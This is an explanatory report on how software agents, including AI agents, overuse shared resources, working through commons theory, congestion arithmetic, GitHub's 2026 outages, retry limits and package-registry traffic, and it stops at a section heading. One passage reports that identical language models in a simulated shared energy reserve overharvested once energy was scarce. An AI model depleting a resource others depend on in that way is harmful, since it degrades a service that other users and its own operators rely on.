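# AI agents and shared infrastructure: how they can overuse common resources, and how to prevent it

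## Shared resources and how their users deplete them

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that many can use, that is hard to close off, and that has less left for others when one user takes a share. Fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation canals are examples, as are many computer systems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) set out the idea in *Governing the Commons*, with examples that included bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose users divide up the processing time. A weather forecast is not a common-pool resource, because one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else.

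Much of the use of shared resources now comes from software. An agent is software that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal. An AI agent runs on a language model, while a bot runs on a simpler program. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Each shared resource usually has a steward, the body that runs or governs it. Agents use code hosts, package registries, computing capacity, radio spectrum, electricity and fish stocks. They can exhaust or clog these resources through their combined use, even when each agent serves its operator well.

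Exhausting and clogging are different failures, and it matters a good deal which of them a steward faces.

### Stocks that regrow

A stock resource regrows from what is left, so overuse today lowers supply tomorrow. Fish are the standard case. Let S be the size of the stock, K the largest stock the environment can carry, and r the growth rate when the stock is small. The usual model of regrowth per period is the logistic curve:

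rS(1 − S/K)

A small stock has few parents, and a stock close to K runs short of food or space, so regrowth is greatest in between. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) credits the biologist Milner Schaefer for the curve's place in resource economics and puts its peak at half of K, where regrowth equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take each period without shrinking the stock.

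With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 10, at a stock of 50. Suppose the users start at that stock and take 12 per round.

| Round | Stock at start | Regrowth | Harvest | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.00 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 9.98 | 12 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 9.94 | 12 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 9.85 | 12 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.73 | 12 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.07 | 12 | 24.1 |
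| 13 | 13.7 | 4.72 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.40 | 8.8 (all that remains) | 0 |

With these numbers, a stock of size S regrows by 10 − 0.004(S − 50)² each round, which is never more than 10. A harvest of 12 therefore shrinks the stock by at least 2 every round, even in the early rounds that look harmless, and the stock cannot settle at any level. Users still harvest 12 in round 13, as they did in round 1, so anyone who watches only their own take doesn't learn of the problem until round 14.

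Overuse becomes harder to correct the longer it continues. After two rounds the stock is 46, and cutting use from 12 to the "sustainable" 10 is no longer enough. Regrowth has fallen to 9.94, so the stock keeps shrinking, though more slowly. After twelve rounds the users would have to stop entirely for five rounds to bring the stock back to 50, and after fourteen nothing is left to regrow.

### Capacity that clogs

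A congestion resource, such as bandwidth, has a fixed capacity at any moment and recovers once the load falls. Overuse makes it less useful while the load lasts but does not reduce the future supply.

A simple game illustrates this. User i chooses an amount of use x_i, total use is X, and user i earns x_i(100 − X). Each unit of use is worth 100 − X, which falls as total use rises, much as a connection slows under heavier traffic. The group's total value is X(100 − X), which peaks at 2,500 when X = 50. If ten users took 5 units each, they would reach that peak and earn 250 each.

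They are unlikely to stay there. If one user goes from 5 to 6, that user's earnings rise from 250 to 294, a gain of 44. The other nine lose 5 each, or 45 in all, so the group as a whole loses 1. All ten have the same incentive to add more. A self-interested user stops only when a little more use would no longer raise their own earnings, which happens at x_i = 100 − X. With ten identical users, that means about 9.1 each, total use of about 91, and a total value of about 826, a third of what they could have had.

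Much of the loss comes from the number of users. If n users each act in their own interest, their total use is 100n/(n + 1) and the total value they get is 10,000n/(n + 1)². A single user would choose a use of 50 and get the maximum value of 2,500, while a hundred users would share a total value of about 98.

Recovery, though, is immediate. As soon as total use drops back to 50, each unit is worth 50 again, no matter how bad the jam was or how long it lasted. A steward of bandwidth can therefore wait to react until after a jam occurs, provided the load does fall, while a steward of fish often cannot. Real resources do not always fit one category or the other. Ostrom points out that a fishery can suffer crowding and the loss of its stock at the same time, and that traffic heavier than the engineers allowed for can destroy even a bridge.

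### Gordon and Hardin on open access

The economic theory of shared-resource depletion grew out of fieldwork. In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. In *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) use Gordon's papers and letters to reconstruct what followed. Landings had not risen in years, though the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen were poor.

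Gordon's explanation was open access, meaning use that no owner, rule or price limits. Someone deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch per boat. But the group's gain depends on how much one more boat adds to the total catch, which is less than the average because part of the newcomer's catch would have gone to others. So boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing. By then the surplus the fishery could have yielded, which economists call rent, is gone. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects this loss of rent.

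Let E be fishing effort, P the fish population, c the effectiveness of a unit of effort and q its cost, with money measured in fish. The catch is cEP and the cost is qE. Entry continues until profit falls to zero, which happens when P = q/c. In the logistic example, with q/c equal to 20, the stock under open access settles at 20, the yearly catch is 6.4, and catching it costs 6.4. A single owner seeking profit would hold the stock at 60, catch 9.6 at a cost of 3.2, and make a profit of 6.4. Open access therefore yields two thirds of the catch at twice the cost. The profit-seeking owner also leaves more fish in the water than someone aiming for the largest catch would, which was one of Gordon's conclusions.

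Parent and colleagues show that Schaefer combined Gordon's economics with a logistic model of the fish stock in 1957. Gordon's own model, from 1954, had assumed that the population falls in proportion to the catch. Parent and colleagues also note that commentators often trace Gordon's reasoning to Frank Knight's 1924 analysis of congestion. In the congestion game, the total value approaches zero as users multiply, just as rent does in an open fishery.

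Most people know the argument from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the biologist Hardin (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. So each herdsman keeps adding animals, and "the inherent logic of the commons remorselessly generates tragedy". The step from 5 to 6 in the congestion game follows the same calculation.

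Little of this was new. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that William Forster Lloyd had made the point in lectures in the 1830s, as Hardin acknowledged, and that Hardin overlooked Gordon and the economist Anthony Scott, whom the field usually credits with the modern theory. Hardin differed from the economists on the remedy. Gordon's analysis pointed towards property rights, which fishery managers later adopted as tradable quotas. Hardin thought users could not escape the problem on their own and that someone would have to impose limits on them. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay influential but conceptually flawed, partly because of this emphasis on coercion.

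Another objection, which Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop made in 1975, seems more damaging. They complained that economists had confused common property with resources open to everyone. Many real pastures, unlike Hardin's, have members, rules and someone keeping count.

### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom agreed that the trap exists, but argued that some groups escape it and others do not, and that a theory in which nobody can escape cannot explain the difference. She also thought that both standard remedies assumed too much. A government that sets limits has to know how much the resource can bear and has to punish the right people. Private ownership needs boundaries, but fish swim across them. Outside control could even create the problem it was meant to solve. When governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had managed, they hired too few foresters to enforce the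 new regulations, and forests where access had been limited became open to anyone.

Her best-known counterexample is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, which the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its land stayed productive for centuries. Families owned their fields and gardens privately but held the high summer pastures in common, under written rules. Articles of 1483 denied grazing rights to outsiders, even those who bought land in the village. A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money. The herdsmen already had to count the cows to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese, which made the limit easy to check.

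Ostrom first looked for specific rules that all such long-lived commons had in common. In a chapter she wrote for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalls weeks of rereading cases and thinking herself "a dope" for not finding any. The regularities turned up one level higher. She called them design principles:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
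2. Proportional costs and benefits: what users may take fits local conditions and what they put in.
3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
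7. Recognition: outside authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource is large, several layers of organisation govern it.

Törbel illustrates most of these principles. The winter-feeding rule tied each family's share to what its own land could support, and families owed maintenance work in proportion to their cattle. All citizens voted on the statutes, and the village belonged to a canton and a federation that did not interfere with it. Other commons illustrate the remaining principles better. In the Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, a first offence might bring a fine of some cash and a little sake, while the worst offences could lead to banishment. Farmers on the canals around Valencia have for centuries taken their disputes to a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral.

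The small first penalty puzzled Ostrom, who had studied the police for fifteen years and knew the theory that a fine must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. She came to see it as a way of showing offenders that others are watching and will catch other rule-breakers too, which makes it easier for them to keep cooperating. Writing and enforcing rules also benefits the whole group, so a self-interested user has reason to leave that work to somebody else. One way to address this is Törbel's practice of letting enforcers keep half the fines.

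*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies from 1 to 5 on how strongly they supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little short of "moderately supportive", and most of the criticism came from theoretical papers with few data. The review also coded 77 individual cases. A case fitted a principle if the principle was present and the commons succeeded, or if it was absent and the commons failed. For every principle, the cases that fitted outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. This is decent evidence that the principles are associated with success, but weaker evidence that adding a missing principle would rescue a failing commons. Many of the case descriptions also lacked information on several of the principles.

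For her original cases, Ostrom deliberately chose small commons, each within a single country, with between 50 and 15,000 users who depended on them for much of their income. Such people meet each other and cannot easily leave. In her laboratory work with colleagues, anonymous subjects who could not communicate overharvested, as the theory predicts, while those who could talk face to face did not. This suggests that meeting helps prevent overuse.

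### What may differ when the users are software

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the same failure among AI agents, in which each agent pursues its task sensibly but together they degrade something they all need. Evidence is needed to determine whether software merely repeats the old problem or changes it. The most direct evidence comes from incidents with AI agents. Incidents with bots show what automation does without a language model, and simulations show what can happen under conditions their designers chose. At least five features of the software might change the problem, but for now all five are hypotheses.

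The obvious difference between agents and human users is speed. Törbel could count its cows once a year because they went up to the pasture once a year. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a committee meets, and better software on fishing boats does not make fish breed faster. If speed matters, the damage should tend to be complete before the steward responds, and automatic limits should work better than deliberation. But software also leaves logs, and checking a log takes much less work than patrolling a forest on horseback, as the Japanese villages did, so monitoring may be the principle that carries over most easily.

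The number of users also matters. In the congestion game, going from ten users to a hundred cuts the total value from 826 to 98, and the number of agents can grow to a hundred or a hundred thousand without any growth in the human population.

Such numbers are possible because agents are cheap to copy. In Gordon's formula, open access keeps drawing in new effort until the stock falls to q/c, so making effort cheaper lowers the level at which the stock settles. If automation cut q/c from 20 to 5 in the logistic example, the open-access catch would fall from 6.4 to 1.9, while a sole owner's profit would rise from 6.4 to about 9. Whether the same improvement in technology is good or ruinous therefore depends on the rules governing access to the resource. An incident in which cheaper agents left an unregulated resource no worse off would count against the hypothesis.

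A fourth difference is that many agents may make the same decision at the same moment. Reid and colleagues list this among their risk factors, and expect it to be worse where agents share an underlying model. The congestion game shows how much timing can matter. Ten users start at 5 each. If they adjust one at a time, each choosing what is best given the others' current use, total use rises from 50 to 91 and stays there. If all ten adjust at once, each sees the others using 45 and picks 27.5, so total use jumps to 275, far beyond the point where use is worth anything. Next, all ten see an overloaded resource and pick zero, and then they all see an empty one and pick 50. A steward could learn almost nothing about this pattern from the average load. Sameness could conceivably help, since ten copies that each treated their own choice as the choice of all ten would settle on 5 each. But in the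 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four identical language models sharing a simulated energy reserve did not show this kind of restraint once energy was scarce.

The fifth is that one operator can hold many accounts. Suppose a steward caps each account at 5, the ideal level for ten users, and one operator opens four more accounts. Total use rises to 70 and each unit is now worth 30. That operator earns 750, up from 250, and the other nine drop to 150 each, although no account has broken the rule. This undermines the first design principle, because nobody can tell who the users are, and the fifth, because an operator can abandon a penalised account and open a new one. In Törbel, a family's share depended on how many cows it could feed through the winter, so registering twice would not have increased it. The number of accounts does not itself cause the harm, since an operator who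 ran all ten agents and bore all the congestion would choose a total of 50.

Reid and colleagues doubt that operators can prevent overuse simply by configuring their agents to hold back, because less scrupulous competitors will quickly take what a restrained agent leaves. The game supports their view. If one of the ten users keeps to 5, each of the other nine does best by increasing its use to 9.5. Total use falls only from 90.9 to 90.5, and the restrained user earns 47.5 while each of the others earns 90. Ostrom found that people will keep to rules they have made themselves, even at a sacrifice, as long as they believe that most of the others are doing the same. Operators usually cannot see how others have set up their agents, so they may have little basis for such a belief.

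## GitHub in 2026: agent traffic, retries and rate limits

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a code host, a service that stores software projects and the history of changes to them. More than 180 million developers were using it by late 2025, according to its yearly survey, *Octoverse* (2025). They share its servers, databases and network connections, which makes GitHub mostly a congestion resource. Many AI agents that write code also work there.

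Developers made nearly a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub in 2025, including nearly 100 million in August, then a record. Monthly commits reached 1.4 billion in April 2026 and 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), a post by its chief technology officer. If the company counted the same way in both years, monthly commits grew about 29-fold in twelve months.

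In an April 2026 update reposted by enggist, GitHub said it had begun a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but had concluded by February that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. It said the "main driver" was a change in how people build software, with agent-driven development accelerating sharply from the second half of December 2025.

The share of traffic that comes from agents is harder to establish. Claw Times (2026) reports third-hand that AI agents opened more than 17 million pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) in March 2026, up from about 4 million the previous September. GitHub's own figures show that merged pull requests roughly tripled, from 43 million a month in 2025 to about 130 million, while commits grew far more. The faster growth in commits is consistent with software making many of them, since a program can commit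 as often as it is set to, but it doesn't prove it.

A single pull request can involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. GitHub pointed out in its April update that when one of these slows down, it affects the others, and retries then add to the traffic.

### The outage of 17 August

At 13:28 UTC on 17 August 2026, GitHub's Central US data centre began to fail under a new peak in traffic. Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces GitHub's full root cause analysis. The failure started when a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic, reached the number of requests it could handle at once. GitHub's automatic scaling software added no capacity because it was set to track the load on the main service and not on the sidecar.

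The overload spread to the load balancers, which divide incoming requests among servers. Four of them reached their limit on network connections. Requests to check users' identities passed through these machines, so authentication slowed down and often failed, which affected features from pull requests to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. At the worst point, about 20% of web requests and requests from other programs failed, as did about half of downloads of archives and raw files. Software inside GitHub's network kept retrying failed requests, which added to the load on the balancers.

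Engineers moved some of the traffic to Northern Virginia. They then paused the load-balancing software on all four machines at once, and most services recovered by 16:36, about three hours after the start.

Copilot took almost four and a half hours longer to recover. Programs that use it need a token, a temporary credential, from a central token service. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, had an undiscovered bug that could make it send many more token requests after one failed and get stuck in a loop. Slow replies during the outage triggered the bug, and traffic to the token service rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers reduced retries inside GitHub, refused token requests at the load balancers, and then let the traffic return gradually. The token service recovered at 21:02, and the incident ended at 21:15, after 7 hours and 47 minutes.

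A congested resource recovers once the load falls, but in this outage the failures were producing load. In *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, Hochstein (2026) notes that two retry mechanisms made the outage worse, although programmers add retries to make systems more reliable. He also points out that GitHub could not have fixed the editor during the outage. Its engineers therefore had to protect the service from their own side.

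The retrying software that GitHub identified was simpler automation, not AI agents, though agents may have helped bring the affected systems close to their limits. The editor's loop was ordinary code, and GitHub had seen similar trouble before the surge in agent traffic. In August 2025, queues of retries overwhelmed the load balancers in front of its search service, and up to 75% of searches failed (GitHub, 2025). On 6 August 2026, the machines that run automated jobs got stuck retrying jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn, which held up the valid ones. That outage lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes (GitHub, 2026).

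### How one request becomes 64

Suppose a user's program calls a gateway, the gateway calls a service, and the service calls a database that is down. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. The service tries the database four times, then reports a failure to the gateway. The gateway calls the service four times in all, so the database receives 16 requests. The user's program also calls the gateway four times, which brings the total to 64 database requests.

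An AI agent that reruns a command after an error adds another layer of retries. If the agent also makes four attempts, the database would receive 256 requests for one piece of work.

Retries can also keep a service down after the original fault has ended. For example, a service might normally receive 80 requests a second and be able to answer 100. Above 100, every reply arrives too late to be useful. If clients try each request up to four times, a brief fault that makes every request fail raises the load to 320 a second. When the fault ends, the replies are still too late, so clients keep retrying and the load stays at 320, even though the service could easily handle the original 80.

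To recover, the steward has to cut new requests to 25 a second, which at four attempts each makes 100 attempts a second. Those requests then succeed at the first attempt, the retries stop, and the steward can let demand climb back to 80. It therefore made sense for GitHub's engineers to refuse token requests outright before letting them back in.

### Keeping retries in check

The usual first remedy is exponential back-off, in which a client doubles its waiting time after each failure, for instance from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16. On its own, this leaves clients that failed together retrying together. Suppose 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and the service can handle 200 requests a second. All 1,000 retry after one second, 200 succeed, and the other 800 retry together two seconds later. The bursts arrive 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the first failure, and the service is idle for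 most of the time in between.

Adding a random delay solves this. If each client sends its request at a random moment in the next eight seconds, about 125 requests arrive each second and nearly all of them succeed the first time. Everyone finishes in about 8 seconds rather than 31. Without the delay, the clients have the same problem as the ten users in the congestion game, who all adjusted at once.

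Back-off spreads attempts out without necessarily reducing their number. A retry budget reduces the number by limiting a client's retries to a small fraction of its traffic, say one retry for every ten new requests. In the example of the service that normally receives 80 requests a second, the load could then rise only to 88, which is within capacity, so the service would recover by itself. With such a budget at each of three layers, traffic could grow by a factor of at most 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, compared with 64 when retries were unrestrained. However, some requests will fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

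After the August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its own services. It also planned to fix the editor's retry loop, but clients built by other people are harder for GitHub to change.

A circuit breaker goes further and temporarily stops the traffic. It might trip when more than half of the last 100 requests have failed, send nothing for 30 seconds, and then let five test requests through. If they succeed, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the breaker waits again. If a service normally receives 80 requests a second, each pause removes 2,400 requests.

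On 26 August, a burst of events arrived on top of a high load and overwhelmed the database behind Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs. The database had no automatic breaker, so engineers had to throttle the incoming work by hand. They set the throttles slightly too high at first, then raised them step by step as the database recovered. The incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. GitHub afterwards planned an automatic breaker. It was already testing load shedding, which drops the least important work first. In its June report, GitHub (2026) described a trial for database queries on 5% of real traffic.

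### How senders can find a fair share

All these methods govern how a client behaves after a failure. Congestion control, which the internet has relied on since the late 1980s, also governs how much the client sends when nothing is failing.

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California campus, about 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson described the collapse and its remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). In the remedy, called additive increase with multiplicative decrease, a sender raises its rate a little at a time while its data gets through and halves it when data goes missing, which usually means the network is full.

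*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks* (Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain, 1989) explains why the combination leads to fair shares. Suppose two senders share a line with a capacity of 100. Sender A starts at 80 and sender B at 10. Each adds 1 per round until their total exceeds 100, and then both halve.

| Overload | A before the cut | B before the cut | A after | B after | Gap after |
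|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 35 |
| 2 | 68 | 33 | 34 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 20.8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 2.2 |

Adding 1 to both senders' rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, but halving both rates also halves the gap, so it shrinks from 70 towards zero even though neither sender has any information about the other. If both senders added and subtracted fixed amounts instead, the gap would stay at 70. Raising and cutting both rates by a percentage would keep A's rate at eight times B's. The method wastes some capacity, since the line in this example is about three quarters full on average.

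The method also needs both senders to comply. If A ignores the signal and stays at 80, B keeps cutting back, and its rate moves between about 10 and 20. A sender can also cheat without breaking the rule, because the method divides the line equally among connections rather than senders. If A opens ten connections and B has one, A ends up with about 91% of the line.

Jacobson's method spread because programmers built it into operating systems, and most people never changed that part. Retry behaviour on GitHub, by contrast, depends on thousands of programs whose developers made their own choices.

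A client can also break the rules by accident. On 5 May 2026, GitHub's own software created virtual machines so fast that it hit an internal rate limit. The response code it received did not trigger its back-off logic. About 13.5% of the jobs that requested a standard machine failed, according to GitHub's report for May (2026).

### Rate limits and how they fail

When the operator of a shared resource cannot rely on users to limit their own use, it has to enforce a limit. A rate limit caps the number of requests one user may make in a given time. Package registries and sellers of AI subscriptions also use rate limits.

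The simplest rate limit counts requests per clock minute. A cap of 600 a minute lets a user send 600 in the last second of one minute and 600 in the first second of the next, or 1,200 in two seconds. A token bucket avoids this. (These tokens are counters, unrelated to Copilot's credentials.) Each user has a bucket that holds, for example, 50 tokens and refills at 10 a second. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A user who has been idle can send a burst of 50, but never more than 70 in any two seconds or 650 in any minute.

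A rate limit has to apply to the right user. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on tasks in the background, and one limit was meant to slow down any single installation (roughly one customer's set-up) that made too many requests. GitHub (2026) reported on its status page that on 9 April 2026 a bug applied this limit to all users. About 84% of requests for new agent sessions were delayed. Waits reached 54 minutes, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds, and about 22,700 workflows started late or not at all.

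An update to a client program had made matters worse by tripling or quadrupling the requests to one internal address, which used up the allowance sooner. In a related incident the same day, another bug kept the limit in force after it should have expired, according to GitHub's report for April (2026). Engineers switched off the faulty mechanism and gave each installation separate credentials.

Operators waited equally long whether their agents had used very little or too much, so the penalty gave them no reason to limit their use. This was very different from the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found.

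Other limits at GitHub have failed in much the same way. In September 2025, a faulty setting made a limiter refuse every request to most of Copilot's features for 25 minutes (GitHub, 2025). On 5 August 2026, a protective limit covered more traffic than GitHub's engineers intended and held up all new agent jobs for 52 minutes, according to *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026). In February, the limit had worked as designed but was too low for a surge in agent traffic. About 154,000 users saw failed requests, and GitHub responded by raising the limit, according to *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026).

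On 26 May, an automated system for reviewing accounts suspended the account that GitHub Actions uses, so no new job could start for over an hour and a half. GitHub has since exempted its own service accounts from automatic suspension.

All this complicates the case for managing fast users with automatic limits rather than human deliberation. The manual throttling on 26 August was slow and began at the wrong level, so automation would probably have helped. But a faulty automatic limit can block everyone within minutes, so it seems sensible to try a new limit on a small share of traffic first, as GitHub did with load shedding.

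### How much of this was a commons problem?

GitHub's chief technology officer wrote in the post on the 17 August outage that the outages of 6 and 17 August "were capacity failures at their core" and that growth did not excuse them. He said neither began with a change to code or configuration, although the root cause analysis of the second mentions a misconfigured automatic scaling policy. With the right settings, GitHub might have absorbed the same peak in traffic. The company attributes its growth largely to AI-assisted and agent-driven work, but it has not published a breakdown of the traffic on 17 August, so the link between agents and that peak is an inference.

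Many of GitHub's other incidents had little to do with load. Its April report lists ten, and traffic or rate limits clearly contributed to only four. The rest included a failed credential change and an automated tool that deleted an address record.

Outages also did not simply increase with the number of agents over the year. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026) counts the hours in which GitHub had at least one open incident of any severity. The total fell from 135 in April to 75 in August, while monthly commits doubled, and it was 54 in October. Meanwhile, GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores. This measure treats a trivial fault and a general outage alike, so it reveals little about the harm to users, but the decline suggests that a steward with enough money can keep up with fast growth.

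GitHub's autumn incidents had a mixture of causes. Oleksy (2026) counted two incidents in the September *GitHub availability report* and eight in the October report. GitHub attributed one of the September incidents, on the 23rd, to failed database maintenance, according to Hochstein (2026) in *Quick thoughts on GitHub’s Sept 23 incident*. On 9 November, GitHub opened an incident titled *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026).

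Anonymous users had already overloaded GitHub's search service on 27 April, when up to 65% of some kinds of search failed. The company first suspected a botnet, a network of computers under one party's control. Its later report described scraping, the automated copying of data, from more than 600,000 internet addresses. Whoever ran it had designed the traffic to avoid GitHub's rate limits. The requests all shared the same identifying details, which points to a single operator.

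The scraping took place within four hours but made up 30% of that day's search traffic. If the other searches were spread evenly over the day, the scraper sent about two and a half times as many requests in those hours as all other users combined.

Limiting requests per address does little against such an operator. At 60 requests an hour each, 600,000 addresses could send 36 million requests an hour, or 10,000 a second, without exceeding the limit. GitHub had to block the traffic by its pattern and expand its load balancers. On 12 and 13 August it again used pattern-based limits to end an overload that affected only logged-out users.

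For logged-in users, GitHub is closer to a crowded private service than to a commons like Hardin's pasture, because it can close accounts, charge fees, slow down heavy users and change its own software. Its owner also bears much of the burden of congestion and so has good reason to prevent it. Anonymous traffic is closer to open access, because whoever runs the service cannot easily tell who is sending requests, and one operator can pose as hundreds of thousands of users.

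GitHub's internal systems are also something of a commons. Its services share databases and the authentication path that failed on 17 August, and on 13 August a routine job that deleted one organisation's data slowed several unrelated services. GitHub has been separating these systems so that one team's load cannot harm another team's services. Dividing a shared resource in this way is much easier with databases than with fisheries.

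GitHub can also add capacity, but users would still have an incentive to overuse it. In the congestion game, if the load at which use becomes worthless doubles from 100 to 200, ten self-interested users double their use. They get four times as much value as before, but still only a third of what they could have had. Adding capacity also has physical limits. GitHub installed as much new hardware in its existing data centres as the available power allowed, and is moving the rest of its growth to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

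## Package registries and Wikimedia: free services under machine traffic

GitHub's owner can pay for more servers with customer revenue, but package registries are mostly free to use, and their operators depend on donations or a single company's support.

A package registry stores reusable pieces of software, called packages, and supplies them to anyone who asks. Maven Central does this for Java, PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and Packagist for PHP. An average application depends on about 180 packages, according to the *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) from Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central.

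To turn source code into a working program, a build tool needs a copy of every package the program depends on. On a programmer's own computer, the tool keeps these copies in a cache and reuses them. But many companies run each build on a new virtual machine, then delete the machine and its cache. If such a company builds a program that depends on 180 packages 200 times a day, it makes 36,000 downloads a day. If it kept the cache between builds, it would download the 180 packages once, and after that only new versions. The repeated downloads are redundant because a published version of a package on Maven Central never changes.

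The usual remedy is a caching proxy, a server inside the company that keeps each package after the first download. A company that doesn't use one saves the effort of setting it up and routing every build through it, but the registry's operator pays for the extra bandwidth. When a registry keeps up with demand, its heaviest users don't notice any slowdown, unlike users in the congestion game, who felt part of the slowdown they caused. Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* describes organisations that downloaded the same components more than half a million times a month, and did so for thousands of components.

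### How much traffic, and whose

*Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) forecasts that package registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the statement jointly with registry operators. The forecast looks cautious, because Sonatype counted 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from only four registries, and downloads from npm, by far the largest, had grown 65% in a year.

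The widely repeated claim that less than 1% of internet addresses account for 82% of the demand on Maven Central comes from Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer. His analysis in Sonatype's 2024 post *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* found that 1% of addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. He then told the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that under 1% of addresses drove more than 80% of the traffic. A columnist for The Register later heard the 82% figure from Fox, and *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (Pam, 2026) reposted it from that column.

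All of these figures come from Sonatype, which recommends using a caching proxy and sells one (there is also a free edition). In 2024, three quarters of the traffic came from customers of the largest cloud companies. The load is clearly concentrated, but counting addresses doesn't show how many organisations are behind it, because many customers can share one address and one organisation can use thousands.

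Most of the load comes through ordinary build tools. According to Sonatype, Maven and Gradle, the two main build tools for Java, account for 81.1% of Maven Central's traffic. Gradle downloads the same files again about four times as often as Maven. Sonatype attributes this to Gradle often running on short-lived machines, and to companies finding it hard to make all their Gradle builds use one proxy. Security scanners, which inspect the packages a company uses, add more downloads. None of this traffic requires a language model, and Fox measured the concentration well before the surge in agent activity that GitHub dates to late 2025.

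AI agents probably add to the load mainly by starting more of the same builds. An agent may run Gradle each time it tests a change to a program, and the registry's logs would then list only Gradle. The 81.1% could therefore include a good deal of agent traffic, but nobody has published a breakdown that shows how much.

Open VSX, the nonprofit Eclipse Foundation's registry of extensions for code editors, is more closely connected to AI because it supplies several AI-based editors, including Cursor. The foundation reported over 300 million downloads a month early in 2026 (*Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads*) and more than 600 million by June (*Open VSX 1.0.0*). Some of that growth must come from people who switched editors, but the foundation estimates in *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* that one developer directing dozens of agents can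 create as much load as twenty or more ordinary users.

### The joint statement and Open VSX's tiers

In 2024, Sonatype first slowed downloads to individual addresses. This missed organisations that spread their downloads over hundreds or thousands of addresses, so Sonatype began grouping addresses by organisation and limiting each organisation's total. The operator with five accounts in the congestion game escaped its cap in the same way, though these organisations probably hadn't planned to escape theirs.

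On 23 September 2025, eight organisations, including the stewards of Maven Central, PyPI and Open VSX, published a joint statement, OpenSSF's *Open infrastructure is not free*. They complained that a few benefactors paid for services that companies used on an industrial scale, often without caching, and that AI was adding to the waste. They proposed funding in proportion to use, tiered access that would stay free for individuals, and paid extras such as usage statistics.

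This is essentially a complaint that users are violating Ostrom's second design principle, that what they take should fit what they put in. The statement offered little on the other principles. It set no limits or penalties, and no large cloud company or build service signed it.

By April 2026, the Eclipse Foundation had a plan to replace Open VSX's uniform rate limit with tiers for different kinds of use. It planned to watch traffic for a period before changing any limits, and it tracked the work on a public page. In April it also launched a paid service for companies that build Open VSX into their products. *Eclipse Foundation Unfurls Managed VSX Registry Service* reports that the first customers were Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor. The foundation says individuals and open source projects still pay nothing.

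Open VSX's plan covers more of the principles. Its tiers link how much users may take to how much they pay, and registering heavy users makes them easier to identify and monitor. Users could follow the plans and comment, but the foundation made the decisions. As announced, the plan had no scale of penalties for repeat offenders and no independent body to hear disputes.

### Penalties that nobody notices

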